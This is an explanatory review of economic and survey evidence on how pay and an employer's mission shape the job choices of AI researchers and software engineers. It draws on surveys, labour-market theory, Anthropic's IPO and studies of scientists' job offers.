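# Money and mission as motives for AI and software engineers: the evidence on career choices

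## What counts as money and what counts as mission

Software engineers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers choose among employers that differ in pay, the problems they work on, colleagues, the freedom to direct their own work, and the purpose the employer says the work serves. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have tried to measure how much each of these affects people's decisions to take, keep or leave a job. This is especially hard to measure in AI, because a company with an ambitious stated purpose can also be one of the most lucrative places to work.

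In August 2026 Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly voiced concern that AI workers were putting money before mission. Three months later the company listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

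If two people joined that company on the same day, one for the shares and the other for its aims, an outside observer would see the same contract, work and fortune. The interview question is meant to tell them apart by having them imagine the money gone, but a candidate who cares only about the shares can easily guess which answer the company wants.

### The parts of pay

Pay in this industry has four main parts. Salary is the most certain. A bonus depends on how the worker or the company performs. Equity means shares in the employer or options to buy them. An employee usually earns equity by staying for a set time, under a schedule called vesting. Future earning power is the increase in later pay that results from the skills, reputation and contacts gained in the job.

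Equity and future earning power make a low salary hard to interpret. Sauermann (2017) points out in *Fire in the Belly?*, a study of startup employees' motives, that young firms may promise higher returns later, for instance through stock options. A researcher who accepts a modest salary at such a firm may be betting on those returns rather than making a sacrifice. Employees can also wait a long time to use their equity, even after the firm goes public. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the listing.

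Health insurance, pensions and paid leave fall between pay and the other attributes of a job. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a survey of the economics of job attributes, reports that they make up about 30 percent of the average American worker's compensation. But most jobs for college graduates offer some version of these benefits, so the benefits probably do little to explain why an engineer prefers one AI company to another.

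Money can also be a means of serving a mission. An altruist can take the best-paid job available and donate the earnings, a strategy known as "earning to give", or can work for a charity and in effect donate labour. Morduch and Szafarz (2019) model this choice in *Altruism and Occupational Choice*. Earning to give is a realistic option at Anthropic, where, Pollard reports, charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for gifts from newly rich employees. Choosing the higher salary therefore does not show that a person lacks interest in doing good. What the person does with the money would be better evidence, but it only becomes available years after the job choice.

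### The several things called mission

People use "mission" loosely for much of what a worker may want from a job besides pay. A more neutral term for all of these things is "non-monetary attributes". In AI work, the important ones are benefit to society, interesting problems, autonomy, influence over the technology, good colleagues and status. Strictly, "mission" means only the purpose an employer says its work serves, and a worker's wish to serve it.

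Hard problems, autonomy, good colleagues and status can each attract an engineer independently of an employer's mission. An engineer who loves hard problems would be just as happy solving them for a trading firm. One who prizes autonomy would be miserable under a controlling manager, however good the cause. Any employer that talented people admire can offer good colleagues and status. Because a noble purpose can itself attract admiration, a worker who wants only to be admired may look mission-driven.

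Influence is the hardest motive to classify as money or mission. Someone who expects AI to transform the world may want a say in how that happens so that it goes well, while someone else may want influence for its own sake. A person who cared only about the outcome would be content for an equally careful and capable colleague to have the same role, but it is not obvious how many people would feel that way.

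Researchers draw the boundaries in different places. *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) divides meaningful work into mission, autonomy, competence (the chance to use one's skills) and relatedness (a bond with colleagues). Two of the experiments it reviews show why the division matters. In one, people stuffing envelopes for political campaigns were 72 percent more productive when they worked for the party they favoured. The task was the same, so the difference came from the cause. In the other, people assembled Lego figures, and experimenters destroyed some people's figures as soon as they were finished. Those people had a reservation wage (the lowest pay they would accept) 40 percent higher than the rest, although the Lego benefited nobody outside the laboratory in either case. People will therefore accept lower pay to avoid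 pointless work even when it serves no social purpose, and a survey question about "meaningful work" can pick up either this preference or commitment to a cause.

Sauermann compares five motives: income, job security, independence, responsibility and intellectual challenge. He does not include contribution to society, though he suggests it for later work. A finding that some group of engineers cares about "non-financial" rewards may therefore have nothing to do with mission.

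Psychologists distinguish intrinsic motivation, which comes from the work itself, from extrinsic motivation, which comes from what a person gets in return for working, such as pay, flexible hours and leave. The two can coexist, and Maryland Today, a University of Maryland publication, describes evidence that they reinforce each other. These terms do not correspond exactly to money and mission, since flexible hours are extrinsic but not money, and enjoyment of a puzzle is intrinsic but not mission.

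### How tastes and pay meet in a market

The economic theory behind most of the evidence goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that unpleasant work tends to pay more. Sherwin Rosen gave the theory its modern form, and in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* he treats it as a problem of assigning workers to jobs. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture notes on Rosen's model, explains that each job is a tied sale in which the worker sells labour and at the same time buys the attributes of the job. The wage is the net result of the two transactions. If two jobs are otherwise equal, the less attractive one has to pay more to attract the same people, and the difference in pay is called a compensating differential.

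Workers also differ in what they want from a job, so people with different tastes end up with different employers, which is called sorting. Sauermann illustrates this with two workers and two jobs. Job 1 scores 2 on pay and 1 on freedom, and Job 2 scores 1 on pay and 2 on freedom. Worker 1 gives pay a weight of 2 and freedom a weight of 1, while Worker 2 has the opposite weights. A worker's utility, or overall satisfaction, from a job is the job's pay score times the worker's weight on pay, plus its freedom score times the worker's weight on freedom.

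| | Job 1 (pay 2, freedom 1) | Job 2 (pay 1, freedom 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (weights: pay 2, freedom 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |
| Worker 2 (weights: pay 1, freedom 2) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 |

Each worker values the matching job at 5 and the other at 4, so Worker 1 chooses the job with more money and Worker 2 chooses the one with more freedom. Both workers value money and freedom, and they differ only in the rate at which they would trade one for the other.

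In the same example, the pay gap reveals little about how much each worker values freedom. Worker 2 gives up one unit of pay for one unit of freedom but would have given up as many as two. Worker 1 would give up only half a unit. Any pay gap between half a unit and two units would therefore sort them into the same jobs. Someone who inferred from the gap of one unit that workers value a unit of freedom at one unit of pay would be wrong about both of them.

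With many workers and many jobs, competition narrows that range until the pay gap is just enough to leave the marginal worker indifferent between the two kinds of job. In Rosen's version, as Williams sets it out, jobs are either clean or dirty. Each worker needs at least Z in extra pay to accept a dirty job, and each firm would have to spend B to clean up. Workers whose Z is below the going pay gap take dirty jobs, and firms whose B is above it offer them. The gap moves until the two groups are the same size. Wages don't reveal that most people in dirty jobs would have accepted a smaller gap, or that most people in clean jobs would have turned down a considerably larger one.

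To apply this to mission, suppose there are 100 equally able engineers. Thirty would give up as much as 30 percent of their pay to work for a cause they believe in, and seventy would give up nothing. If employers with that cause have 20 jobs to fill, they can pay 30 percent less and still fill them. If they have 40 jobs, at least ten must go to engineers who will accept no cut. Unless the employers pay people differently for the same job, the pay gap then disappears, even though the thirty care about the cause as much as before.

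Something like this seems to happen among nonprofits. Jones (2015), in *The supply and demand of motivated labor*, found that the pay penalty for nonprofit work was largest in places where nonprofits needed only a small share of the workforce. Where they needed many workers, they ran out of motivated ones and had to raise wages. So if a large AI company paid as much as other employers, that would be poor evidence that its staff do not care about its purpose.

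The marginal worker can also value a job benefit more than the average worker does. In a field experiment that Mas describes, the average call-centre applicant would give up about 8 percent of pay for the option to work from home. Only about a tenth of workers had that option at the time, so the marginal worker valued it more highly, at an estimated 21 percent of pay.

There is good evidence that workers' tastes differ. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. In American employment records, 40 percent of moves between employers are to lower-paying firms, which Mas cites as a sign that people change jobs for reasons other than wages alone. But workers are far from fully sorted into jobs that match their tastes. Mas finds the evidence for such sorting favourable on balance but uneven. For example,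 people who strongly dislike irregular schedules are no less likely to have them.

### Three obstacles to measuring motives

Evidence on motives comes in two broad forms. Stated preferences are what people say they value or would choose, and revealed preferences are what their choices imply they value. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more. They have good reason to when the subject is mission, because saying you joined a company to help humanity sounds better than saying you joined for the shares.

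Hypothetical questions can nonetheless work well. In the research on working from home, survey respondents choosing between imaginary jobs would give up 8.4 percent of pay for the option, compared with 7.8 percent among real applicants. Mas suggests that such questions work because they resemble decisions people make throughout their careers. That is reassuring for attributes like flexible hours but less so for mission, because saying you care about mission can earn moral credit in a way that wanting to work from home does not.

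Behaviour in the labour market can also make people look more mission-driven than they are, because a low salary demand can reflect caution as well as devotion. When an employer describes its work as a benefit to humanity, candidates tend to accept lower pay. The usual explanation is that they expect the job to be meaningful. *Pay Suppression in Social Impact Contexts* proposes instead that candidates believe asking for more would break an expectation that they value the work for its own sake. They may be right, since Maryland Today reports that organisations pass over good candidates in a search for people with purely intrinsic motives.

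Wage comparisons can also mislead because more able workers tend to get both higher pay and better working conditions. Suppose a product company and a research laboratory both make offers to two engineers. The more sought-after engineer is offered $300,000 by the company and $270,000 by the laboratory, and the other is offered $200,000 and $180,000. Both would take a 10 percent pay cut by choosing research. If the first chooses the laboratory and the second the company, the data will show the researcher earning $70,000 more, and freedom to do research will seem to raise pay. Economists call this ability bias, and it is a common explanation for estimates of compensating differentials that have the wrong sign. For example, jobs with an option to work from home pay more in ordinary wage comparisons, even though experiments show that workers would take a pay cut to have that option.

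One remedy is to compare several offers made to the same person, as the economist Scott Stern did with biologists. Another is to follow people who change employers. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) did this with American tax records and found that the average nonprofit worker earned 5.5 percent less than the average worker at a for-profit firm. Differences between the workers accounted for 80 percent of that gap, leaving a pay penalty of about 1 percent for the nonprofit job itself. The raw comparison therefore exaggerated the sacrifice, unlike in the example of the two engineers, where it hid one.

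Job attributes also come bundled. A person who joins an AI company with a strong mission may also get famous colleagues, large amounts of computing power and valuable equity. Employers also don't keep the other attributes constant when they change one. Mas notes that flexible schedules often come with stressful responsibilities. In AI, a single belief can also support both motives. Someone convinced that the technology will transform the economy has reason to think the work matters and to expect the shares to rise.

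No single method deals with all of this. Surveys are the only direct way to ask people for their reasons, but people tend to give answers that flatter themselves. Real offers and wages show what people gave up, provided the researcher can hold ability constant. In a field experiment, an employer can randomly vary one sentence of a job advertisement to isolate the effect of one feature of the job, but the work is often short-term or low-paid and very different from work at an AI laboratory. Employment records show who moved where but not why. Studies that follow the same people from before their first job can help separate the preferences they already had from those they developed at work. The hiring contest among AI companies since 2023 involves the relevant workers and enormous sums, but there is no comparison group, and many accounts come from people who have a stake in how their choices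 look.

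## What engineers and AI researchers say they want

In surveys, AI researchers and software engineers say that pay matters a good deal when they choose a job, and many say that interesting work and freedom matter at least as much. Results vary more for purpose, which ranks fairly high in some surveys and last in others. Some of this variation comes from differences between the people who answered, and a surprising amount comes from how the question was asked.

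### AI researchers before the boom

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of AI PhD graduates conducted in the winter of 2019–20 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers identified nearly 3,500 people who had written AI-related dissertations at top-ranked American universities and found email addresses for 2,325 of them. Of these, 254 completed the survey, a response rate of 11 percent. The survey predates ChatGPT by almost three years, so its results are best read as a record of what graduates wanted at that time.

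Respondents rated nine features of a job as extremely, somewhat or not at all important. Between 64 and 70 percent rated each of these four as extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the freedom to pursue their own research interests. About half gave that rating to location, salary and social impact. Fewer gave it to family considerations or to access to computing power and data.

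The four favourites concern the work, the people and the researcher's own prospects, so none is mission in the strict sense. One of them, opportunities for growth, partly reflects future earning power, so a respondent who rated growth above salary may have preferred later income to present income.

Aiken and colleagues also asked respondents to select up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose their first job after the PhD. As before, at least half picked each of the four favourites, and 63 percent picked location. Social impact, however, seemed less relevant to these decisions than to what respondents found attractive in a job.

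People may like the idea of doing good more than they act on it, but there are other possible explanations. New graduates may have had few offers that differed much in social impact, or may have come to care about it later. The limit of five picks could also have pushed social impact off some lists, although location did well under the same limit. Both questions also rely on self-reports, so the comparison is between people's stated ideals and their memories of how they chose, not their observed choices.

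Respondents' views of whole sectors are consistent with social impact being a secondary attraction. Social impact was what they liked most about non-profit jobs, but they found the pay unattractive. Only 34 percent were at least somewhat likely to consider such a job, compared with 75 percent for academia and 68 percent for large companies. Government jobs also scored fairly well on social impact, but only 31 percent would consider one. Recruiters had approached fewer than one in five respondents about a job in either sector, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the reluctance.

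Among international PhDs working in the United States, 61 percent included salary and benefits in their five reasons for choosing their first job, compared with 41 percent of US citizens. Citizens more often included social impact (42 percent) and being near family and friends (43 percent, against 12 percent of the international group). But when respondents rated each feature separately, Aiken and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the importance of salary.

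The two results are compatible. An American who uses one pick on family and another on social impact has only three left, and may leave salary off the list without caring any less about it. Someone who has already moved to another continent is less likely to use a pick on living near relatives. This cannot be the full explanation, because 44 percent of the international group used a pick on immigration concerns, and no citizen did. Even so, the 20-point gap is not enough to conclude that foreign researchers care more about money, especially since the international group had only 69 people.

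The survey probably understates how much money matters, because it over-represents academics, who have already accepted lower pay in return for research freedom. Academics made up 54 percent of respondents, whereas an earlier CSET count based on CVs found 34 percent of similar graduates in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. Respondents rated academic pay as unattractive.

In another survey from the same period, *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences what would matter if they considered moving to another country. Ninety-one percent chose professional opportunities and environment, 79 percent lifestyle and culture, 66 percent the political climate and 60 percent personal relations. Pay was not among the six options. Some respondents presumably counted it under professional opportunities,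 but the figures don't show how many.

### The wider AI workforce in 2024

Semafor and G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* is a survey of 750 people in the United States who had AI-related responsibilities in technology companies or IT departments in late 2024. The content studio of Semafor, a news organisation, produced the report in a paid partnership with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi that is itself an employer in the market the report describes.

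Respondents most often rated job security (70 percent) and competitive salary and benefits (68 percent) as very important, and 67 percent said the same of work-life balance. Only 43 percent were very satisfied with their pay, compared with 48 percent each for job security and work-life balance.

Respondents also picked the three things that would make them seriously consider a job offer. Base salary and bonus came first, chosen by 38 percent, followed by the chance to work on cutting-edge AI technology (33 percent) and better benefits (32 percent). Alignment between their own values and the company's purpose, the option closest to mission, came last at 13 percent.

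Semafor and G42's own figures on job offers suggest that compensation matters more than cutting-edge projects, freedom to experiment and a sense of "shaping something bigger", although they tell employers the opposite in their introduction. Any employer would benefit if skilled workers cared less about pay, which is a reason to rely on the figures rather than the introduction.

Of the 750 people whom Semafor and G42 call AI experts, 521 had less than three years' experience and 596 were team leads or higher, so at least 367 were both. Among respondents who said they focused on research, 70 percent were interested in a future in IT infrastructure and support. Many respondents sound like technology managers who had recently taken on AI duties, and probably few were training large models. The survey is better evidence about the broad workforce that uses AI than about the staff of AI laboratories.

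Seventy percent of staff at associate level or below rated flexibility to work at home or in the office as very important, compared with 53 percent of team leads and above. Among features of a new role, team leads rated hands-on experience with new technology (64 percent) and support for innovation (62 percent) highest.

Sixty-nine percent of team leads rated pay as very important, compared with 60 percent of associates, but associates were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would immediately consider switching jobs for a higher salary. Some of this could be chance, since the sample included only 148 associates. The two results can also both be true if the ratings reflect how much pay matters in general and willingness to switch reflects how much a raise would matter now. Only 36 percent of associates were very satisfied with their pay, compared with 45 percent of team leads, so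 a raise would matter more to them.

Answers differed in a similar way by type of work. Forty-four percent of research-focused respondents would immediately consider moving for a higher salary, compared with 62 percent of those who put AI systems into use. The researchers were also more likely to rate autonomy in decisions as very important (51 percent, compared with 39 percent), which fits what the CSET survey found about research freedom. But half of the research-focused group said they would consider leaving only for a "substantial" offer, which suggests that they were comfortable in their jobs but would still move for enough money.

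### What software engineers rank highest

Software engineers have answered such questions in much larger numbers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys its users every year. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 24,900 people ranked 14 attributes of their current job, plus "other", by how much each contributed to their job satisfaction. The nine highest were as follows.

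| Attribute | Overall rank | Median rank | Most common rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and trust to manage one's own tasks | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Competitive pay and benefits | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Solving real-world problems | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Innovation through challenging, complex problems | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Control over quality | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Job stability and career growth with one employer | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Collaboration and support from a team | 7 | 7 | 8 |
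| Working with new technologies | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Liking one's manager | 9 | 8 | 14 |

Autonomy ranked highest overall, but only narrowly, with a median rank of fourth compared with fifth for pay. Pay and real-world problems had the same median rank and the same most common rank, so their order depends on some finer detail of the scoring.

Stack Overflow's accounts differ on whether pay or solving real-world problems came second. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) lists autonomy, pay and real-world problems, in that order, which matches the published table. A Stack Overflow page aimed at managers puts "meaningful problem-solving" second and pay third. The table is the better authority, but the result is too close to give either order much weight.

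Job stability's overall rank can mislead, because a sizeable minority of developers care about it more than anything else on the list. At least half ranked it seventh or lower, but first place was its most common position. The option also covered two different things, stability and career growth with a single employer, so someone who wants a secure income but expects to change companies every few years would have had trouble ranking it.

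No named option in the list mentions benefit to society or the employer's purpose, so a developer who had joined a company for its cause could have said so only under "other". The closest option is "solving real-world problems", but that also covers making payroll software or targeting advertisements more precisely. Its high rank is good evidence that developers like their work to be useful to someone, but weak evidence that they want to serve a mission.

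### Has pay become more important since 2022?

Earlier research had found that flexibility contributed more than salary to developers' satisfaction, but Stack Overflow (2025) reported that remote work no longer had the larger effect in its 2024 survey. Hybrid and remote developers in the United States, Germany and Britain rated their satisfaction at around 7 out of 10. Satisfaction was noticeably higher only among the best-paid quarter, whether they worked remotely or on site.

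Even that effect of salary varied by type of job. Among mobile, back-end and full-stack developers, only the best-paid quarter reached the 8-to-10 range that Stack Overflow classes as happy. For engineering managers and developers of desktop software, satisfaction was about the same at every level of pay.

Changes in developers' circumstances could have produced the new pattern even if developers had not started to care more about money. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 12 percent of respondents worked fully remotely in 2019 and 43 percent in 2022, and hybrid work then became the most common arrangement. Once most of the people who want to work from home are doing so, remote work no longer separates the satisfied from the dissatisfied. Pay also fell in 2024, by around 7 percent for the same roles across the ten countries with the most respondents.

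Surveys from the following years do little to settle the matter. In 2025, median pay rose for many roles, including by 15 percent for back-end developers, and the share of respondents who were happy at work rose from 20 to 24 percent. Stack Overflow thought higher pay was the likely reason. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the happy share fell to 22 percent and the unhappy share rose from 28 to 33 percent. The other 45 percent described themselves as complacent.

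Stack Overflow's survey also reaches different people each year. About 49,000 took part in 2025 and about 31,000 in 2026, when many developers had begun asking AI their simple questions and visiting the site less. A change of a few points may reflect who still answers the survey. To show that developers' priorities had shifted, Stack Overflow would need to ask the same people the same ranking question over several years.

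There is even less evidence that developers have come to value job security more, although they have had reasons to. The share who said AI was not a threat to their job fell from 68 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2025. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes a market in which job offers were easy to find before 2020 but developers now spend months looking for work. Developers may feel less secure without giving security a higher priority, and neither observation measures that priority.

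In the same results, the share of respondents working in one-person organisations rose from 4 to 10 percent in one year. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents may have made it possible to run a company alone, but also that people who can't get hired are working for themselves. Someone who saw only employment records might mistake the whole increase for a growing preference for independence.

### What highly motivated developers have in common

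*A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (Amit and Feitelson, 2024) examined what distinguishes highly motivated developers from the rest. Between 2019 and 2021, 521 developers completed the survey. Amit and Feitelson recruited most of them through social media, particularly Reddit, and the rest by email through GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The participants included both volunteer and salaried developers.

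Each developer answered questions about one software project. Amit and Feitelson counted developers as highly motivated if they rated the statement that they regularly had high motivation to contribute to the project at least 9 on a scale from 1 to 11. Fifty-two percent of developers qualified. Amit and Feitelson then tested how well each of 11 possible motivators, including enjoyment, payment, a sense of community and ideology, predicted high motivation.

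Their main measure, called precision lift, compares people who have a given motivator with everyone who answered the relevant questions:

precision lift = (share highly motivated among those with the motivator ÷ share highly motivated overall) − 1

A lift of zero means that a motivator does not help predict whether a developer is highly motivated. Among developers paid for their work on the project, 58 percent were highly motivated, a lift of 0.10, which means they were about 10 percent more likely than average to be so. Community had the highest lift, at 0.35, followed among the positive motivators by challenge (0.20) and then enjoyment and recognition (both 0.18).

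Payment was one of the weakest predictors. It had the same lift as learning and project ownership, but it classified the fewest people correctly of the ten positive motivators (the eleventh, hostility from other developers, is negative). When 124 participants answered again more than a year later, payment was the only motivator with a negative lift, and Amit and Feitelson concluded that their result for payment was not robust.

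Ideology, like pay, was only weakly correlated with high motivation. Just over half of the participants said that they contributed to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, because of ideology, but the correlation between that answer and high motivation was only 0.14, slightly below the 0.15 for payment. Considering the project important had a stronger correlation, at 0.35, though people can call a project important because their company depends on it. Enjoyment had the strongest correlation, at 0.51, but section 1 distinguished enjoyment from mission.

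No single motivator guaranteed high motivation. Even among people with a strong sense of community, a third were not highly motivated. Amit and Feitelson also built models that combined all the motivators. These classified between 62 and 77 percent of developers correctly, compared with about 52 percent for guessing that everyone was highly motivated. Other models predicted with up to 94 percent accuracy whether a person's motivation had improved since the first survey, but they used data from only 60 people, and the researchers warned of a very high risk of fitting noise.

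The comparison is also somewhat biased against pay, because participants answered only yes or no about payment but rated most of the other motivators on an 11-point scale. A developer on $40,000 and one on $400,000 would both have answered yes. The study therefore compares paid developers with volunteers and cannot show the effect of a higher salary. The researchers also could not examine the effect of starting to receive pay, because only one person in the follow-up had gone from unpaid to paid.

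Amit and Feitelson took unusual care to check whether people's answers were believable, and their results are a reason for caution about surveys. Comparing answers with GitHub records showed that participants overestimated their productivity and the quality of their code. People's answers to the main question about motivation had a correlation of only 0.52 with their answers a year or more later. More than half of the unpaid participants answered a question about satisfaction with their pay, apparently with another job in mind. Developers may well flatter themselves about their motives too, especially since others can't inspect motives as they can code.

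### Why the answers differ

Pay and purpose rank quite differently across the surveys. None included a question about mission in the strict sense, so the last column shows the closest item.

| Source | Form of question | Pay | Closest item to mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Rate each feature | About half: extremely important | Social impact, about half: extremely important |
| Aiken and colleagues | Pick up to five reasons for a past choice | 41% of US citizens | Social impact, 42% of US citizens |
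| Semafor and G42 | Rate each feature | 68%: very important | Values fit, 50% of associates: very important |
| Semafor and G42 | Pick top three in a job offer | 38% | Values fit, 13% |
| Stack Overflow | Rank sources of satisfaction | 2nd | Real-world problems, 3rd |
| Amit and Feitelson | Correlation with high motivation | 0.15 | Ideology, 0.14; project importance, 0.35 |

Rating job features doesn't require respondents to choose between them. A person can call every feature extremely important, and most CSET respondents rated all nine as at least somewhat important. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out which features people would miss, but they reveal little about what people would give up to get them. Ratings are also inflated for features that sound admirable, because respondents can support a good cause on a questionnaire without giving up anything else.

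Admirable motives can get less support when people have to choose only a few. In the Semafor and G42 survey, half of the associates called alignment with the company's purpose very important, but only 13 percent of all respondents put it among their top three reasons to consider an offer. Because the first figure covers only associates, part of the gap may reflect differences between junior and senior staff. But many people can also value a company's purpose without it deciding their choice.

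A full ranking forces even more choices, and it doesn't show how much more one item matters than the next. An engineer who ranks autonomy first and pay second may think them almost equal or think autonomy ten times as important. Averaging the ranks also hides groups with strong and opposite views, as happened with job stability.

How well a feature of a job predicts satisfaction or motivation depends on how much that feature varies among the people in the study. If everyone at a company earns the same excellent salary, pay cannot explain why some are happy and others are miserable. A researcher might report that pay doesn't predict satisfaction there, but the staff might still leave within a week if the company halved their salaries.

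The same thing happens when people choose between jobs. An engineer might give autonomy a weight of 3, pay a weight of 2 and mission a weight of 1, then score her current job and an offer from another company out of 10 on each.

| | Weight | Current job | Offer | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Pay | 2 | 5 | 8 | +6 |
| Mission | 1 | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Weighted total | | 43 | 45 | +2 |

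She takes the offer because of the pay. She could still truthfully say in a survey that autonomy matters most to her, because the two jobs offered equal autonomy and it therefore had no effect on her decision. She would have gained even more by moving if the offer had scored 7 on mission, and would have stayed where she was if it had scored 2. A choice depends on the weight a person puts on each feature multiplied by the difference between the options, and a survey of priorities measures at best the weight.

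If the leading AI companies all offer hard problems, able colleagues and plenty of freedom, researchers could sincerely put those things first and still choose among the companies based on pay or mission. Universities and companies differ much more in all of these respects.

Motivation at work is even further removed from the choice of a job. Amit and Feitelson asked how keen people were to contribute to projects they had already joined. Developers who would never have joined without a salary were not among the volunteers, so they could not be counted as unmotivated ones. Pay may have had its effect earlier, by determining who joined.

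By their figures, highly motivated volunteers spent an average of 10.8 hours a week on the project, more than twice the 4.5 hours of less motivated volunteers. Among paid developers the gap was only about two hours, with averages of 27.9 and 25.8. Even the less motivated paid developers put in far more time than the highly motivated volunteers, presumably because their jobs required it.

An older theory by the psychologist Frederick Herzberg and colleagues, which Amit and Feitelson discuss, allows for this kind of difference. It holds that positive motivation usually comes from the work itself, while external conditions such as pay mainly cause dissatisfaction when they are bad. An engineer could then leave a fascinating job because the salary was too low, but a high salary in the next job might not make them any more enthusiastic. Pay would therefore look unimportant in a survey of motivation,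 but might look decisive in a survey of people who had just resigned.

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking respondents to choose between complete jobs that differ in both salary and freedom, the method that gave realistic results in the research on working from home. None of the surveys of engineers and AI researchers here did that. They show that many developers rank autonomy above pay, but not whether a typical developer would give up 2 percent of their salary or 20 percent for more autonomy. To estimate that, economists have turned to the job offers that scientists and engineers actually receive.

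## How much pay engineers give up for other things

In 2004, Scott Stern published a study comparing the job offers that individual biologists received. If one employer offers a biologist $90,000 and allows publishing, while another offers the same biologist $105,000 but forbids it, differences in ability can't explain the $15,000 gap. Later researchers have estimated the monetary value of other features of technical jobs, including new technology and remote work.

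### Several offers to the same scientist

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a top university or medical centre and looking for long-term work. According to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of teaching materials on the economics of research, 66 of them had more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, Stern recorded the basic salary, whether the employer let its researchers publish their discoveries, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether a new hire could continue postdoctoral projects.

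When Stern compared job offers without accounting for who received them, employers that favoured science appeared to pay slightly more, though the difference was small enough to be chance. When he compared offers made to the same person, those employers paid less, a trade-off that ability bias had hidden in the first comparison.

His main estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a discount of 17 percent (1 − exp(−0.19)), though Williams describes it as about 20 percent. A biologist with a $100,000 offer from an employer that didn't favour science could expect about $83,000 from one that did. The pattern remained when Stern left out university jobs, so low academic pay alone didn't produce it. Jobs with excellent colleagues and a free choice of projects also tended to pay less than the same person's other offers.

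The biologists may have valued science at more than the pay they lost. Taking part in open science can make a company's research more productive, and a scientist who has other offers can bargain for a share of the gain. In Stern's model, this pushes pay up while the scientist's liking for science pushes it down:

pay difference = ability × (scientist's share of the productivity gain − value the scientist places on science)

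For example, a scientist with an ability of 1 might be willing to give up $30,000 to do open science. If open science makes her worth $20,000 more to the employer and she gets half of that, the science job pays $20,000 less than the other one ($10,000 − $30,000). An observer would see a sacrifice of $20,000, although she would have accepted one of $30,000. If the productivity gain were $80,000, the science job would pay $10,000 more, even though she would value science just as much.

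Researchers may instead accept part of the discount to raise their future pay, since published papers show other employers how good they are. Williams notes that Stern's study does not rule out this explanation.

The sample was also small, and the estimate describes the offers employers made, which may not match what scientists were willing to accept. Science-oriented employers might have made less serious offers, so Stern checked whether the offers people turned down differed from those they took, and found no sign that they did. He could not check everything an employer knew about a candidate.

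Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) used Stern's finding as the starting point for a model of academic and private research, which Williams also sets out. In the model, a company can order its scientists to work on the most profitable project, and scientists dislike losing that choice. The company therefore has to pay them extra:

extra pay = chance that scientist and employer prefer different approaches × cost to the scientist of following the employer's

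If a scientist dislikes following the employer's approach when they disagree as much as losing $50,000, and expects to disagree 40 percent of the time, they would need $20,000 in extra pay to give up control over their projects. A scientist who expects to disagree only 10 percent of the time would need $5,000. A mission could therefore lower pay demands without anyone making a sacrifice, because people who share an employer's aims would choose much the same projects anyway and lose little by giving up control.

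Comparisons between universities and companies give less clear results. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists shrank from 28 to 13 percent after allowing for differences between the people in each sector and their choice of where to work. Academics could have expected less pay in industry if they spent more time on research, but more if they spent more time on development. A university scientist who builds working products may therefore be giving up much more pay than a colleague who does basic research.

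### Scientists who would stop publishing for nothing

Stern's estimate is an average for a small elite group, and scientists vary widely in how much they care about publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Among those most likely to seek jobs in industrial research, over a third would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Some candidates would not have given it up for almost any amount of pay.

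Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, obtained such prices from 1,400 junior life scientists. Each person stated the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing. Someone who would accept $100,000 at a firm that allows publishing and $110,000 at one that forbids it values being allowed to publish at $10,000. Someone who would accept $100,000 at either firm would give up publishing for no extra pay.

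These choices are hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than Stern's real offers. But they show how much pay each respondent would trade for other things, including respondents no employer would ever need to tempt. A market pay gap can't show this for everyone, as the example of the 100 engineers in the first section illustrated.

People differ in how much pay they would give up for the same benefit, so they sort easily into firms that suit them. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) found that life scientists who wanted careers in industry cared particularly little about publishing. A firm that keeps its research secret can hire such people without paying them much extra. Some scientists saw publishing as a burden, so a firm that wants its staff to publish may have to pay them to do it.

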